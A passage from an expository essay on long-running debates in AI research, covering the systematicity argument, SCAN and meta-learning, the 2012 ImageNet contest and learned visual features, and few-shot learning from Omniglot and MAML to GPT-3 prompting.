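Pinker and Prince had also objected that a network for the past tense could not share what it learned with a network for another form, such as the *-ing* form. Kirov and Cotterell trained a single network on four verb forms at once, and it learned the past tense faster than before. They had less success in reproducing how children learn. With the training data held constant, the network switched between right and wrong forms of individual verbs several times before settling, as some researchers have observed in children, but there was no general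 phase of decline and recovery. They also conceded that their network could probably learn patterns that no language has, and left open which patterns are harder for such networks to learn.

### What people do with invented verbs

A network can give the right answers without working as people do. Invented verbs are a better test of whether it works as people do, because they have no right answer to memorise. Albright and Hayes had asked people for the past tenses of verbs such as *rife*, and recorded how often they gave the regular *rifed* or the irregular *rofe*. Kirov and Cotterell compared these frequencies with their network's probabilities. The correlation was 0.48 for regular forms and 0.45 for irregular ones, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 for the rule learner.

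Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network twenty times from different random starting weights. It was accurate on real verbs every time, and they called Kirov and Cotterell's claims about that accuracy "undoubtedly correct". But how closely it resembled people varied with the starting weights alone, with correlations for regular forms ranging from 0.15 to 0.56. They then trained fifty networks and treated each as one participant in the experiment, which gave correlations of 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. The rule learner, by then sixteen years old, fitted best on six of eight comparisons with people's answers and ratings.

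Stopping the training early improved the fit, but the networks then got only 6.5% of real irregular verbs right. Adult English speakers know the real verbs and also have sensible intuitions about invented ones, but networks with this design could not do both at once.

Transformers, the newer kind of network behind today's language models, have not clearly fixed this. The best transformers tested in *How do we get there?* (2022) matched people well on regular forms of invented verbs but poorly on irregular ones. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compared transformers with 107 Spanish speakers on fifteen invented verbs and found that none of the transformers generalised as the speakers did.

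None of this vindicates Pinker and Prince's own theory, however, in which a single rule adds *-ed* to regular verbs regardless of how they sound. Albright and Hayes's program, the model that fits people best, also uses explicit rules, but it has many overlapping ones and gives each a confidence score based on how reliably it works for verbs with similar sounds. The program therefore predicts that people will find *-ed* more natural on some invented verbs than on others, and Albright and Hayes found that they do.

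### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, were concerned with thought in general. "Systematicity" is their name for the way that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think certain related things. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, whether or not they believe it.
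2. This regularity needs an explanation. A mind capable of only one of these thoughts is conceivable, but there don't seem to be any.
3. A symbolic system explains it. Its representation of "John loves Mary" has separate parts for John, Mary and loving, so it already has everything it needs to build "Mary loves John".
4. A network does not explain it. Nothing about units and weights requires such parts, and a designer could as easily wire up a network that had only one of the two thoughts.
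5. A network could be wired to copy a symbolic system, but the symbolic description would then do the explaining and the network would only be the hardware.

The last step means that Fodor and Pylyshyn set no limit on what a network might do. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language that has only four sentences: *a* loves *a*, *a* loves *b*, *b* loves *a* and *b* loves *b*. A machine could store the four as a list and use each one perfectly. But the list would not explain why every speaker of the language has exactly those four, since a list of three would have been just as easy to store.

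Connectionists replied in several ways. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, pointed out that connectionists had often built structured representations into networks. Paul Smolensky, a leading connectionist, conceded that symbolic systems get systematicity almost automatically, while networks need ingenuity to achieve it. He proposed representing a thought by multiplying a pattern for each thing (such as John) by a pattern for its role (such as the one who loves). By 1994 there were many such models, and *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) judged it generally unclear whether they explained systematicity without simply implementing a symbolic system.

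Kenneth Aizawa disputed the claim that symbols explain systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts his argument that a machine can compute with separate symbols for John, Mary and loving and still not be systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that someone could contrive such a machine, for instance by adding a clause that stops one name from appearing in certain positions. But they reply that this takes extra work, so symbolic systems are systematic by default.

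That answer saves the argument but changes it, because if the explanation lies in what a system does by default, then what trained networks do by default matters. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) side with Fodor and Pylyshyn but accept this point in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*. They think a single systematic network would prove nothing, but a training method that reliably produced systematic networks would contradict the central criticism.

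### SCAN and the 2023 network

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks could generalise to new commands, using a set of commands in simplified English called SCAN. According to Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, SCAN's 13 words generate 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping, and then walking three times. Standard networks did well when the test commands were chosen at random from the whole set. They failed when the correct action sequences were longer than any in training. They also failed when they had seen "jump" only by itself in training and had to work out "jump twice" from commands like "walk twice".

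The problem persisted in better networks. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) reports that an ordinary transformer trained on SCAN made no errors on the random selection but got 99.27% of the "jump" commands wrong.

Lake and Baroni then kept the transformer but trained it by meta-learning, in which a network trains on many small learning problems so that it gets better at learning new ones. They generated 100,000 of these problems, each with its own miniature language. In each, the network was given some example instructions with their translations into coloured circles, and had to translate new instructions in the same language. In the test language, *dax* means red, *wif* means green and *lug* means blue. *Blicket* puts the colour after it between two copies of the colour before it, and *kiki* swaps what comes before it with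 what comes after. So *wif blicket dax kiki lug* means blue, green, red, green. The network had not been trained on this language, and its weights stayed fixed during the test.

Twenty-five people took the same test, with 14 examples to study and 10 instructions to translate. They got 80.7% right, and 72.5% when the answer was longer than any they had studied. Lake and Baroni's network got 82.4% and 77.8%. They had mixed humanlike mistakes into its training at about the rate people make them, which makes these scores less striking. In the best of ten training runs, the network's top answer was right every time, which is more impressive. A version of the method also cut errors on SCAN's "jump" commands to 0.22%, but it still got every SCAN command wrong when the action sequence was longer than those in training.

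### Whether the 2023 network is systematic

Lake and Baroni said they had successfully addressed Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. Woydt and colleagues soon reexamined Lake and Baroni's network and found that in 179 of the 200 languages set aside for validation, the combination of rules had already occurred in training under different labels. On its three worst languages of the 200, the network got only 41%, 52% and 54% right, which shows that it can fail badly but not how often.

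Goodale and Mascarenhas give a better idea of how often the network follows new instructions correctly. They took the language from the test with people, generated 100 instructions at random, and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. It was always right on 51 of them and always wrong on 25. Its accuracy on one instruction was 62% when the colour it had to use in a new way was green and 16% when it was yellow, though the choice of colour should make no difference.

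The network also could not learn rules outside the range of its training, in which each word's rule had produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a new word meaning "repeat three times", but not one meaning "repeat nine times" or "repeat once". When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably learn "repeat four times" from examples, although its training included lengths three and five. Nobody has given people these new tests, but someone who could repeat a dot three times and five times could almost certainly repeat it four times.

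Lake and Baroni had acknowledged part of this, writing that their method does not automatically handle kinds of generalisation the network has not practised. The new failures are more serious than that limitation, because many occurred in the same language on which Lake and Baroni had reported success.

### What networks can do and what explains people

Large language models make a stronger case than Lake and Baroni's network, which had only about 1.4 million weights. Griffiths, Lake (who built SCAN) and colleagues review the evidence in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025). They observe that a language model doesn't come across in conversation as understanding "dogs chase cats" but not "cats chase dogs". Language models also write computer programs, which are highly symbolic. Even for GPT-2, a small early model, about 67% of the sentences it wrote had a grammatical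 structure that appeared nowhere in its training data.

Griffiths and colleagues also note that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can still alter a model's behaviour in ways it shouldn't, and that image generators have trouble attaching properties to the right objects. The image generators' weakness later became the subject of a bet. They conclude that the gap between networks and people in combining ideas is smaller than ever but has not closed.

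The evidence has largely settled the claim about performance. It is clearest for the past tense, where Corkery and colleagues looked for faults in the 2018 result and confirmed its accuracy. Pinker and Prince had never ruled out such a result, but they had blamed many of the 1986 failures on connectionist architecture and expected similar networks to repeat them. Whether an encoder-decoder is similar enough is debatable, but it avoided the main failures without a built-in rule.

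Defenders of symbols can fairly say that systematicity is less settled. Goodale and Mascarenhas deny that the 2023 network even behaves systematically, and they are right, but that network is weak evidence about networks in general. The only score they cite for a large language model on this task is GPT-4's 58% in 2023, which doesn't show how well the models of 2026 would do.

Connectionists, on the other side, might object that the claim about explanation has been settled too. Griffiths and colleagues argue that we can no longer infer symbols in the mind from certain abilities, because networks without built-in symbols now have those abilities. They would still use symbols to describe the problem a mind solves, but would use something like a neural network to explain how the mind solves it.

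This is a good argument against anyone whose only evidence for symbols was behaviour, but it doesn't explain why people are systematic. As Griffiths and colleagues note, networks show these abilities only after training on data from symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. A language model may be systematic because the people who wrote its training text were, and Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to explain why those people are systematic. Children also learn from systematic speakers, but they hear roughly 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions. Networks trained on as many words as a child hears do not yet have strong symbolic abilities.

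In *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025), the philosopher Matthieu Queloz similarly thinks the challenge has lost much of its force as a prediction that networks will struggle, but that nobody can answer the theoretical argument with a benchmark score. He would answer it by denying that systematic thinking requires a language of thought, meaning an inner code of symbols. He argues that what people think about has parts that can be recombined, but it doesn't follow that whatever does the thinking is built the same way.

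Vegner and colleagues want researchers to look inside networks for systematic representations instead of relying on behaviour, partly because some networks have passed SCAN using simple tricks. This could reveal a lot about networks, but it might not end the dispute. If researchers found separate, reusable parts for John, Mary and loving inside a language model, Fodor and Pylyshyn's supporters could say that the model had implemented a symbolic system, which they had always accepted was possible. Their opponents could say that it had learned to do so from examples, with no symbols built in. Both descriptions would be true, and neither side has said what finding would make it abandon its position.

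## Whether computers should learn visual features or be given them

Most computer vision researchers once thought that experts should design features, the measurements a program takes from an image before identifying what it shows. Geoffrey Hinton and a few others thought that a neural network should learn them from examples. Jitendra Malik, a vision researcher at Berkeley who doubted neural networks, recalls telling Hinton what would change the minds of other vision researchers. A contest in 2012 and a second test in 2014 persuaded nearly everyone that programs recognise objects better with learned features.

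### Features designed by hand

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers, one or more for each pixel. A small movement of the camera changes most of these numbers, even though the scene is the same. Vision researchers therefore designed features that would stay fairly stable. SIFT, which David Lowe published in 2004, finds distinctive patches in an image and describes each one so that a program can match it in other photographs. HOG, or histograms of oriented gradients, records how strongly the edges in each small region run in each direction. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 for detecting people.

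Many systems then turned these descriptions into a "bag of visual words". KubeDojo's *The Vision Wall* explains that such a program sorts the patches into a dictionary of common types and counts how often each type occurs, ignoring where each patch appears. A simple classifier uses the counts to predict whether the picture shows, say, a bicycle.

Yann LeCun (2010), a neural network researcher at New York University, called this the traditional "shallow" architecture in a talk and stressed that its features are not learned. The simplest version of the classifier is Rosenblatt's perceptron with much better tests. The classifier learns its weights from labelled examples, but experts had to do considerable work to design the features, as LeCun (2013) noted in a lecture.

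### What a convolutional network learns

A convolutional network learns the features as well. Its basic part is a filter, which is a small grid of weights. At every position in the image, the network multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath and adds up the results, so a filter that responds to a horizontal edge in one corner will respond to it anywhere.

The best-known example is SuperVision, which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton built in Toronto for the 2012 contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) reprints their original paper with a new prologue and epilogue. The network's first layer has 96 filters, each covering 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, for about 35,000 weights in total. Connecting every input number to every unit in that layer, with a separate weight for each connection, would have taken about 44 billion.

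Four more convolutional layers each apply filters to the previous layer's output, so their units respond to combinations of simpler features and cover larger parts of the picture. Three ordinary layers follow, and the last one gives a probability for each of 1,000 categories. Backpropagation adjusts all the layers together, using only the correct labels.

After training, the first layer's filters responded to edges at various angles and to blobs of colour. Nobody had programmed the network to detect edges, but it learned features similar to the edge directions that HOG records. At the last hidden layer, photographs of dogs in quite different poses produced similar patterns of activity, as did photographs of elephants, even though their pixels had little in common. Krizhevsky and colleagues printed five examples and put many more in a supplement.

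People still designed part of the system. They used the same filter across the whole image, which assumes that an edge means much the same thing wherever it appears, and they kept the filters small, which assumes that pixels are most closely related to those nearby. Krizhevsky and colleagues called such assumptions "strong and mostly correct".

### Why most vision researchers were sceptical

The number of weights was one good reason for doubt. SuperVision had 60 million, but its 1.2 million labelled photographs supplied only about 12 million bits of information, since picking one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits. A network with far more weights than bits of training information can memorise its training examples and fail on new ones, which is called overfitting. Earlier datasets supplied far less information. Caltech-101, a standard collection of the 2000s, had 9,000 images according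 to slides by ImageNet (2017), or about 60,000 bits by the same calculation.

Researchers also worried about training, because nobody could guarantee that gradient descent in a deep network would avoid a poor local minimum. Société informatique de France (2019) suggests that this explains the community's reluctance to use deep networks, which seemed very hard to train with gradient descent alone.

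Some reviewers also objected that they learned nothing from a neural network. LeCun complained about the reviews of a paper his group had submitted to CVPR 2012, the field's leading conference. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, the conference rejected it because it used neural networks and therefore "provided no insight into how to design a vision system". The paper was probably *Scene Parsing with Multiscale Feature Learning, Purity Trees, and Optimal Covers* (Farabet, Couprie and colleagues, 2012), which a machine learning conference accepted later that year.

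That summary of the reviews comes from the side that won, and it may make the reviewers sound more foolish than they were. Someone who wants to understand vision can reasonably ask why a program works, because a good score with no explanation does little to help people design the next one. But Krizhevsky and colleagues also say that most of the field believed nobody would ever solve the problem just by showing a network pictures and the names of the objects in them, a stronger claim that a single success could refute.

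Malik's own doubts were about the evidence. In a 2017 essay introducing the paper's reprint in *Communications of the ACM*, he wrote that vision researchers regarded the small images on which networks had done well as "toy datasets". He recalled telling Hinton that convincing the field would take results on "the real-world datasets that we used". According to Malik, Hinton took the advice to heart, and Malik likes to think it helped inspire the 2012 paper.

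This story relies on Malik's memory, and he had a reason to enjoy telling it. The prologue by Krizhevsky and colleagues covers the same years but doesn't mention the conversation. Malik gives no date or score and names no dataset, so any version in which he dared Hinton to win the ImageNet contest goes beyond what he wrote. His scepticism is less in doubt. According to a report by the software company Cadence on one of his later talks, he admitted that in 2010 he thought neural networks were over-hyped, at a time when conferences would invite him onto panels to argue against them.

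### The 2012 contest

Fei-Fei Li's group made a harder test possible by assembling ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs. The annual ImageNet contest began in 2010 and attracted more than fifty institutions (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). Entrants had about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 categories and another 50,000 for checking their progress. In 2012 the organisers scored each program on 100,000 photographs whose labels they kept secret.

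A program could name five categories for each photograph and was marked wrong only if none of them was correct. This top-five rule makes sense because a photograph of a dog behind a fence might be labeled either "dog" or "fence".

| 2012 entry | Top-five error (%) |
|---|---|
| One convolutional network | 18.2 |
| Average of five networks | 16.4 |
| Average of seven, two with extra training images | 15.3 |
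| Runner-up, using hand-designed features | 26.2 |

The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks. It classified about 11,000 more test photographs correctly than the runner-up, far too many to be due to chance. Two of the seven networks had first trained on the whole of ImageNet, which slightly inflated the lead, but the other five together were still almost ten percentage points ahead. Progress with designed features had been much slower. On the 2010 contest's photographs, the best published error rate had fallen only from 28.2% to 25.7% before SuperVision reduced it to 17.0%.

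The sceptics had been right to worry about overfitting, which Krizhevsky and colleagues found to be a serious problem even with 1.2 million photographs. They reduced it by training on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and by using dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in some layers each time the network sees an example. They also replaced the S-shaped curve used in 1986 with the function max(0, x). The old curve is nearly flat at both ends, so hardly any error signal gets through there. In one comparison, a network with the new function learned six times faster than one with a similar S-shaped curve.

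SuperVision won by learning only from labeled images, which also surprised some researchers who believed in learned features. Malik recalls in his essay that Hinton, LeCun and others had put a lot of effort into learning without labels, with little success on the benchmarks the field cared about.

### Finding objects as well as naming them

Malik attended the October 2012 workshop where the winners presented their results. He wrote that everyone was impressed but people argued about how far the result would extend. They questioned whether other groups could reproduce it, and whether a network that could name the main object in a photograph would be any use for finding several objects in a cluttered scene.

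PASCAL VOC, an older benchmark, tested this second ability. A program had to draw a box around every object from twenty categories, such as cars, cats and chairs. The score, mean average precision, is high when a program finds most of the objects with few false alarms. Progress on PASCAL had stalled, and its training set was far too small to train a network of SuperVision's size.

Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014) got round this with a method called R-CNN, described in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*. They trained a convolutional network on ImageNet's labels, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on the smaller PASCAL set. To analyse a new photograph, R-CNN picks out regions that might contain an object, runs the network on each, and passes the resulting features to a simple classifier. It scored 53.3% on the 2012 edition of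 PASCAL, a relative improvement of more than 30%, so the previous best was at most about 41%.

R-CNN was a good test of the features in particular because it kept much of the old design. A separate method still proposed the regions, and a simple classifier still made the final decision. Its results on PASCAL also addressed the complaint that ImageNet was the wrong test, since vision researchers had been using PASCAL for years. Malik, a sceptic, was one of the four people who built R-CNN, and he accepted the result when it went against him. Cadence reports him saying, "Like Keynes, I changed my belief."

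### The gelato bet

R-CNN puzzled Alexei Efros, another vision researcher at Berkeley. ImageNet and PASCAL used very different sets of labels, so he wondered why training on one helped with the other. He thought the million extra photographs might have mattered more than the labels. On 23 September 2014 he and Malik made a bet about it, and Efros quotes the terms in *“The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!” (almost) 10 Years Later* (2023).

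Efros would win the bet if, by 23 September 2015, a method existed that could "match or beat the performance of R-CNN on Pascal VOC detection" without using extra human annotations, such as ImageNet's labels, to prepare the network. PASCAL's own labels were allowed. If he won, Malik would buy him one gelato with two scoops, one chocolate and one vanilla. The quoted terms don't include what Efros would owe if he lost.

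Efros lost the bet, but 2015 was also the year of four early papers on self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from tasks built out of unlabelled data. In the paper Efros co-wrote, the network was given two patches cut from a photograph and had to work out where one lay relative to the other. Doing this well requires some knowledge of what objects look like, such as that a cat's ears are above its nose.

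When the claim came true depends on how strictly one reads the bet. *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance-level Discrimination* (2018) reports a label-free method that scored about 65% on the 2007 edition of PASCAL, 11 points below the 76.2% of a network trained on ImageNet's labels but well above R-CNN's 53.3%. R-CNN's score came from a different edition, and the 2018 method benefited from a newer detector and a deeper network, but the bet's terms mentioned only R-CNN's performance. On a literal reading, the kind of method Efros bet on probably existed by 2018.

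The fairer comparison uses equally modern networks for both approaches, and in that comparison labels lost their advantage in object detection around 2019. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports 76.6% without ImageNet's labels and 74.7% with them, though it chose the best network design for each approach separately. *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019) found that the two approaches performed equally well on the same task. Labels still gave a clear advantage in sorting images into categories when the features were kept fixed. Efros was therefore right about detection, but he lost his bet because the result came about four years after the deadline.

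In his 2023 talk, Efros qualifies his own side's success. Many label-free methods train a network to treat several altered versions of one photograph, perhaps cropped or recoloured, as the same. Someone has to choose the alterations, and Efros counts that choice as a kind of supervision.

### Why the argument ended so quickly

Malik and the winners agree that researchers in the field changed their minds within a year or two of the contest. The arguments over perceptrons and past tenses went on for decades. The obvious difference is that the contest had a shared benchmark, with the same training photographs for every contestant and test labels that none of them could see. *Academic competitions* (2023) calls the contest a catalyst and a test bed for deep learning in vision, but says it did not produce the new methods.

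The 2012 ImageNet result combined a large margin with a test that sceptics took seriously, and neither had been enough by itself. The ImageNet contests of 2010 and 2011 had changed few minds about networks. *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* points out that a convolutional network won a traffic-sign contest in 2011 with a third of the errors of the nearest rival program, and half those of people. But traffic signs are flat, standardised and designed to be easy to recognise, so a sceptic could set that result aside.

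Other groups could also check the result. Krizhevsky and colleagues released their code, and training had taken them less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Malik's worry that the finding might be fragile was therefore easy to investigate, and he reports that students and company employees soon got networks to work in many settings. All this is consistent with the speed of the change, but a single case can't show how much each factor mattered.

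In the terms used here, the dispute is settled in part. Learned features work better for recognising objects, and the losing side agreed. But the contest didn't have to answer the demands for guarantees and insight, which were overtaken as the field advanced without meeting them. Malik wrote in 2017 that there was still no convincing proof that training would work reliably, and that experimenters would press on and leave the explanation to theorists. By then researchers had found that tiny, deliberate changes to an image could fool these networks, which suggests that the reviewers had good reason to want more insight.

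The contest's winning error rate kept falling, to 6.7% in 2014 and 3.57% in 2015, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In 2015 a network beat a trained person's error rate of roughly 5% for the first time. The organisers retired this part of the contest after 2017, when the winner's error rate was 2.25%.

The dispute ended quickly, but it had lasted more than twenty years if counted from around 1990, when LeCun was already training convolutional networks by backpropagation. For most of that time nobody could have run the test that settled it, because ImageNet, which Krizhevsky and colleagues call "the essential missing ingredient", did not exist until 2009.

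## Whether learning from a few examples needs a special method

SuperVision, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, learned each category from about 1,200 labelled photographs. A person can recognise a letter of a foreign alphabet after seeing it once. Few-shot learning means learning a new category or task from a handful of examples, and one-shot learning means learning it from a single example.

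Researchers disagreed about how machines would become able to learn from a few examples. Some cognitive scientists thought a program would need built-in knowledge of how parts make up things. Many machine learning researchers preferred meta-learning, which means training a program on many small learning problems. Others expected ordinary, broad training to be enough.

### The Omniglot experiment

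In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (December 2015), Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum used a handwriting test to argue for built-in structure. They had collected Omniglot, a set of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems, with each character drawn by 20 people. It records pen movements as well as the finished images.

In the main test, a person or program sees one image of an unfamiliar character and has to find the same character among 20 drawn by someone else. All 20 come from the same alphabet, so some look alike. Random guessing would be wrong 95% of the time.

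Their program, Bayesian Program Learning (BPL), represents a character as a set of instructions for drawing it. It assumes that people produce characters as follows:

1. They choose a number of strokes, and a number of smaller movements within each stroke.
2. They build each stroke from a library of basic pen movements and start it somewhere in relation to the earlier strokes, such as at the end of the last one.
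3. Each time they draw the character, the movements wobble a little, and the whole character may be shifted or stretched.

To recognise a character, BPL searches for instructions that would probably have produced the first image, I₁. It then adjusts those instructions to fit another image, I₂, and calculates log P(I₂ | I₁), the log probability of the second image given the first. A high score means the two images probably show the same character. People designed the overall scheme, but BPL used 30 alphabets that were not in the test to learn its library of movements and how much drawings of the same character vary.

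| | Error after training on 30 alphabets (%) | Error after training on 5 alphabets (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5 | not applicable |
| BPL | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Network trained to compare two images | 8.0 | not tested |
| Ordinary convolutional network | 13.5 | 23.2 |
| BPL restricted to one stroke per character | 14.0 | not tested |

BPL could also draw characters. Judges saw nine human drawings of a new character beside nine by BPL, and correctly identified BPL's 52% of the time. Only 3 of the 48 judges did reliably better than chance.

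The comparison with neural networks slightly favored BPL, because it had learned from recordings of pen strokes and the networks only from finished images. Some of BPL's lead may therefore come from better information. The version restricted to one stroke is a fairer comparison because it had the same information as the full program, and it made about four times as many errors.

Lake and colleagues concluded that building concepts from parts, modelling how examples are produced, and learning from related concepts "will be critical" to closing the gap between machines and people. They thought neural networks might also succeed if they incorporated these principles.

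### Easier tests and better networks

Several groups soon reported networks with error rates as low as BPL's. *The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) pointed out that most of these groups had made the test easier by mixing characters from different alphabets, which are simpler to tell apart, and by rotating each training character to get four times as many.

Prototypical networks, a popular meta-learning method, had an error rate of 4.0% on the easier test. When Lake and colleagues ran the method on the original test, its error rate was 13.7%, no better than that of the ordinary network of 2015. With five training alphabets, the error rate rose to 30.1%. Nobody had yet built another system that attempted all five Omniglot tasks, which include drawing new examples and inventing new characters.

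One network had already reached a 1.5% error rate on characters from a single alphabet, after training that included rotated and distorted copies of characters. Lake and colleagues objected that most people know only one or a few alphabets, so a network that needs 30 alphabets and their rotations isn't learning as people do. That is a fair objection to the network as a theory of human learning, but it doesn't matter for building a program that reads unfamiliar characters.

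*A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021) then described a network that beat both people and BPL on the original test without any rotated copies. The network, which compares parts of one image with parts of the other, had an error rate of 2.5%. With the added assumption that the 20 images to be labeled showed 20 different characters, it made no errors. With only five training alphabets, its error rate rose to 21%, but adding rotated copies reduced that to 4.9%, close to BPL's 4.2%.

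A program can recognise characters from one example without knowing how people draw. Polis and Ilin did design their network to compare parts, but that is a weaker kind of built-in structure, and the network can't draw. Researchers who wanted one system for several tasks kept more of BPL's approach. *Learning Task-General Representations with Generative Neuro-Symbolic Modeling* (2020) describes a model that combines neural networks with a symbolic drawing procedure. The model handled four Omniglot tasks, with a 5.7% error rate in classification, and needed much less design by hand than BPL.

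### How MAML trains a network to learn quickly

The best-known meta-learning algorithm is MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, proposed for any model that learns by gradient descent. It looks for starting weights from which a very small amount of further training will work well. The procedure goes like this:

1. Start with random weights, θ.
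2. Pick a batch of small tasks. One might be to tell five kinds of animal apart, given one photograph of each.
3. For each task, copy the weights and take a step of gradient descent on the few examples, giving θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ). Here L is the task's error, ∇L is its slope with respect to each weight, and α sets the size of the step.
4. Measure the error of the adjusted weights, L(θ′), on other examples from the same task.
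5. Add up these errors over all the tasks and change the original weights to reduce the total: θ ← θ − β∇ΣL(θ′), where β is a second step size.
6. Throw away the copies and repeat with new tasks.

Ordinary training reduces the error of the model's current weights. MAML reduces the error they will have after one more training step on each task, which can lead to quite different weights. Suppose a model has a single weight θ and two tasks. Task A's error is θ²/2 and task B's is 2(θ − 10)², so the best weight is 0 for A and 10 for B. Ordinary training on both settles at 8, near B's best weight, because B's error rises more steeply. But that steepness also means that a training step on B covers more of the distance to its best weight than a step on A does. With a step size of 0.2, MAML therefore settles at 2, closer to A's best weight.

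| Starting weight | Total error before the step | Total error after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (ordinary training) | 40 | 20.8 |
| 2 (MAML) | 130 | 6.4 |

MAML's starting point is much worse until the model begins to learn.

Finn and colleagues tested their training method, MAML, on mini-ImageNet, a benchmark made from 100 of ImageNet's categories. The network had to sort photographs into five categories it had never seen, with one labelled example of each, so guessing would score 20%. MAML scored 48.7%, while a network trained the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on the five examples scored 28.9%. The gap of almost 20 points made it reasonable to think that learning from a few examples needed its own training procedure.

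### What happened when the ordinary method got a fair trial

Most of that lead arose because the ordinary method had been poorly trained. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, retested the competing methods under the same conditions. Earlier researchers had trained the ordinary method without the usual cropped, flipped and recoloured copies of the photographs, so it had overfitted. Chen and colleagues added the copies, trained a network to classify the benchmark's training categories, froze its features, and then trained only a new final layer on the five examples. This method scored 42.1%.

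They then changed the final layer to compare an image's features with one learned vector per category, using only the angle between them. This encourages the network to produce similar features for all images in the same category. The score rose to 48.2%, compared with 46.5% for their own run of MAML.

In a second experiment, which was closer to real use, Chen and colleagues trained networks on mini-ImageNet's general categories and tested them on bird species, with five examples of each. The plain version of the ordinary method was 65.6% accurate, compared with 62.0% for the best meta-learning method and 51.3% for MAML. MAML improved a great deal when they trained it for 100 steps on the new examples instead of a few. It had been trained to adapt to tasks much like its training tasks, and the bird species required a larger adjustment.

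Meta-learning still did better in some comparisons. On an easy version of Omniglot with one example per character, MAML scored 98.6% and the better ordinary method 95.4%. Chen and colleagues attributed the gap to the lack of altered copies in that experiment. When the training categories were also birds and there was one example of each new species, matching networks, a meta-learning method, scored 73.5% with a deeper network, against 67.0% for the better ordinary method. Meta-learning seems to help most when there is only one example and the new task closely resembles the training tasks.

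Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Few-Shot Image Classification*, simplified the ordinary method further and still got better results. They trained a network to classify images into all 64 of mini-ImageNet's training categories at once. For each new task, they kept the network unchanged and fitted a simple linear classifier to its features. They also tried self-distillation, in which a second network of the same design learns to reproduce both the correct labels and the first network's probabilities.

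| Accuracy on mini-ImageNet (%) | One example per category | Five examples per category |
|---|---|---|
| MetaOptNet, the best earlier meta-learning method | 62.6 | 78.6 |
| Ordinary training and a linear classifier | 62.0 | 79.6 |
| The same with self-distillation | 64.8 | 82.1 |

The first two rows are nearly tied, but the ordinary method was simpler. On a more varied benchmark of ten datasets, it beat the best earlier result by about seven points on average. Using labels to learn the features also made little difference. In a separate comparison with one example per category, a network that learned its features from unlabelled photographs scored 56.1%, compared with 57.6% for one that used labels.

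Joshua Tenenbaum co-wrote the Omniglot papers and Tian's paper. Sorting photographs is only one of the abilities he and Lake had asked for, so his work on both doesn't show that he had changed his mind. Tian and colleagues also said their result didn't count against meta-learning in general, and they thought MAML might still be the better choice when a system learns by trial and error. Some researchers still use it, as in *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026).

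For photographs, the evidence settled the narrower claim that a network that already has good features can learn new categories from a few examples without special training for it. Meta-learning remains useful in some conditions.

### Putting the examples in the prompt

The argument moved from photographs to language when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. This language model had 175 billion weights, about ten times as many as the largest earlier model of its kind. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), it was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 could often do a new task when given examples in its prompt, the text that a user gives it to continue.

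Suppose a shop wants to sort its customers' complaints. Someone could give a model this prompt:

> The parcel arrived crushed: delivery
>
> You charged me twice: payment
>
> The app will not open: software
>
> My card was refused:

The most probable next word is "payment", so a capable model writes that.

MAML and the linear classifier would both use the three labelled complaints as training data to change some of the weights. The shop could then save the altered model and use it without the examples. With a prompt, the weights stay the same, and the network uses the examples as part of its input when it calculates what should follow the last line. If the shop deletes the examples, the model has no information about which labels to use.

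OpenAI's researchers compared prompts with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit, usually between 10 and 100. Performance with many examples improved dramatically as models got larger. GPT-3 gained this ability by learning to predict text, without training on a purpose-built collection of few-shot tasks.

Supporters of meta-learning reply that training on ordinary text may be a kind of meta-learning, with tasks that nobody had to design. Text is full of lists, tables and repeated patterns, and a network that can pick up a pattern from the first few lines will predict the rest better. The 2023 network that learned invented words for colours, also without changing its weights, was deliberately trained by meta-learning. The supporters are probably right about how the ability arises, but they give up the practical claim that it needs a special method, since the training procedure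 for text was the ordinary one.

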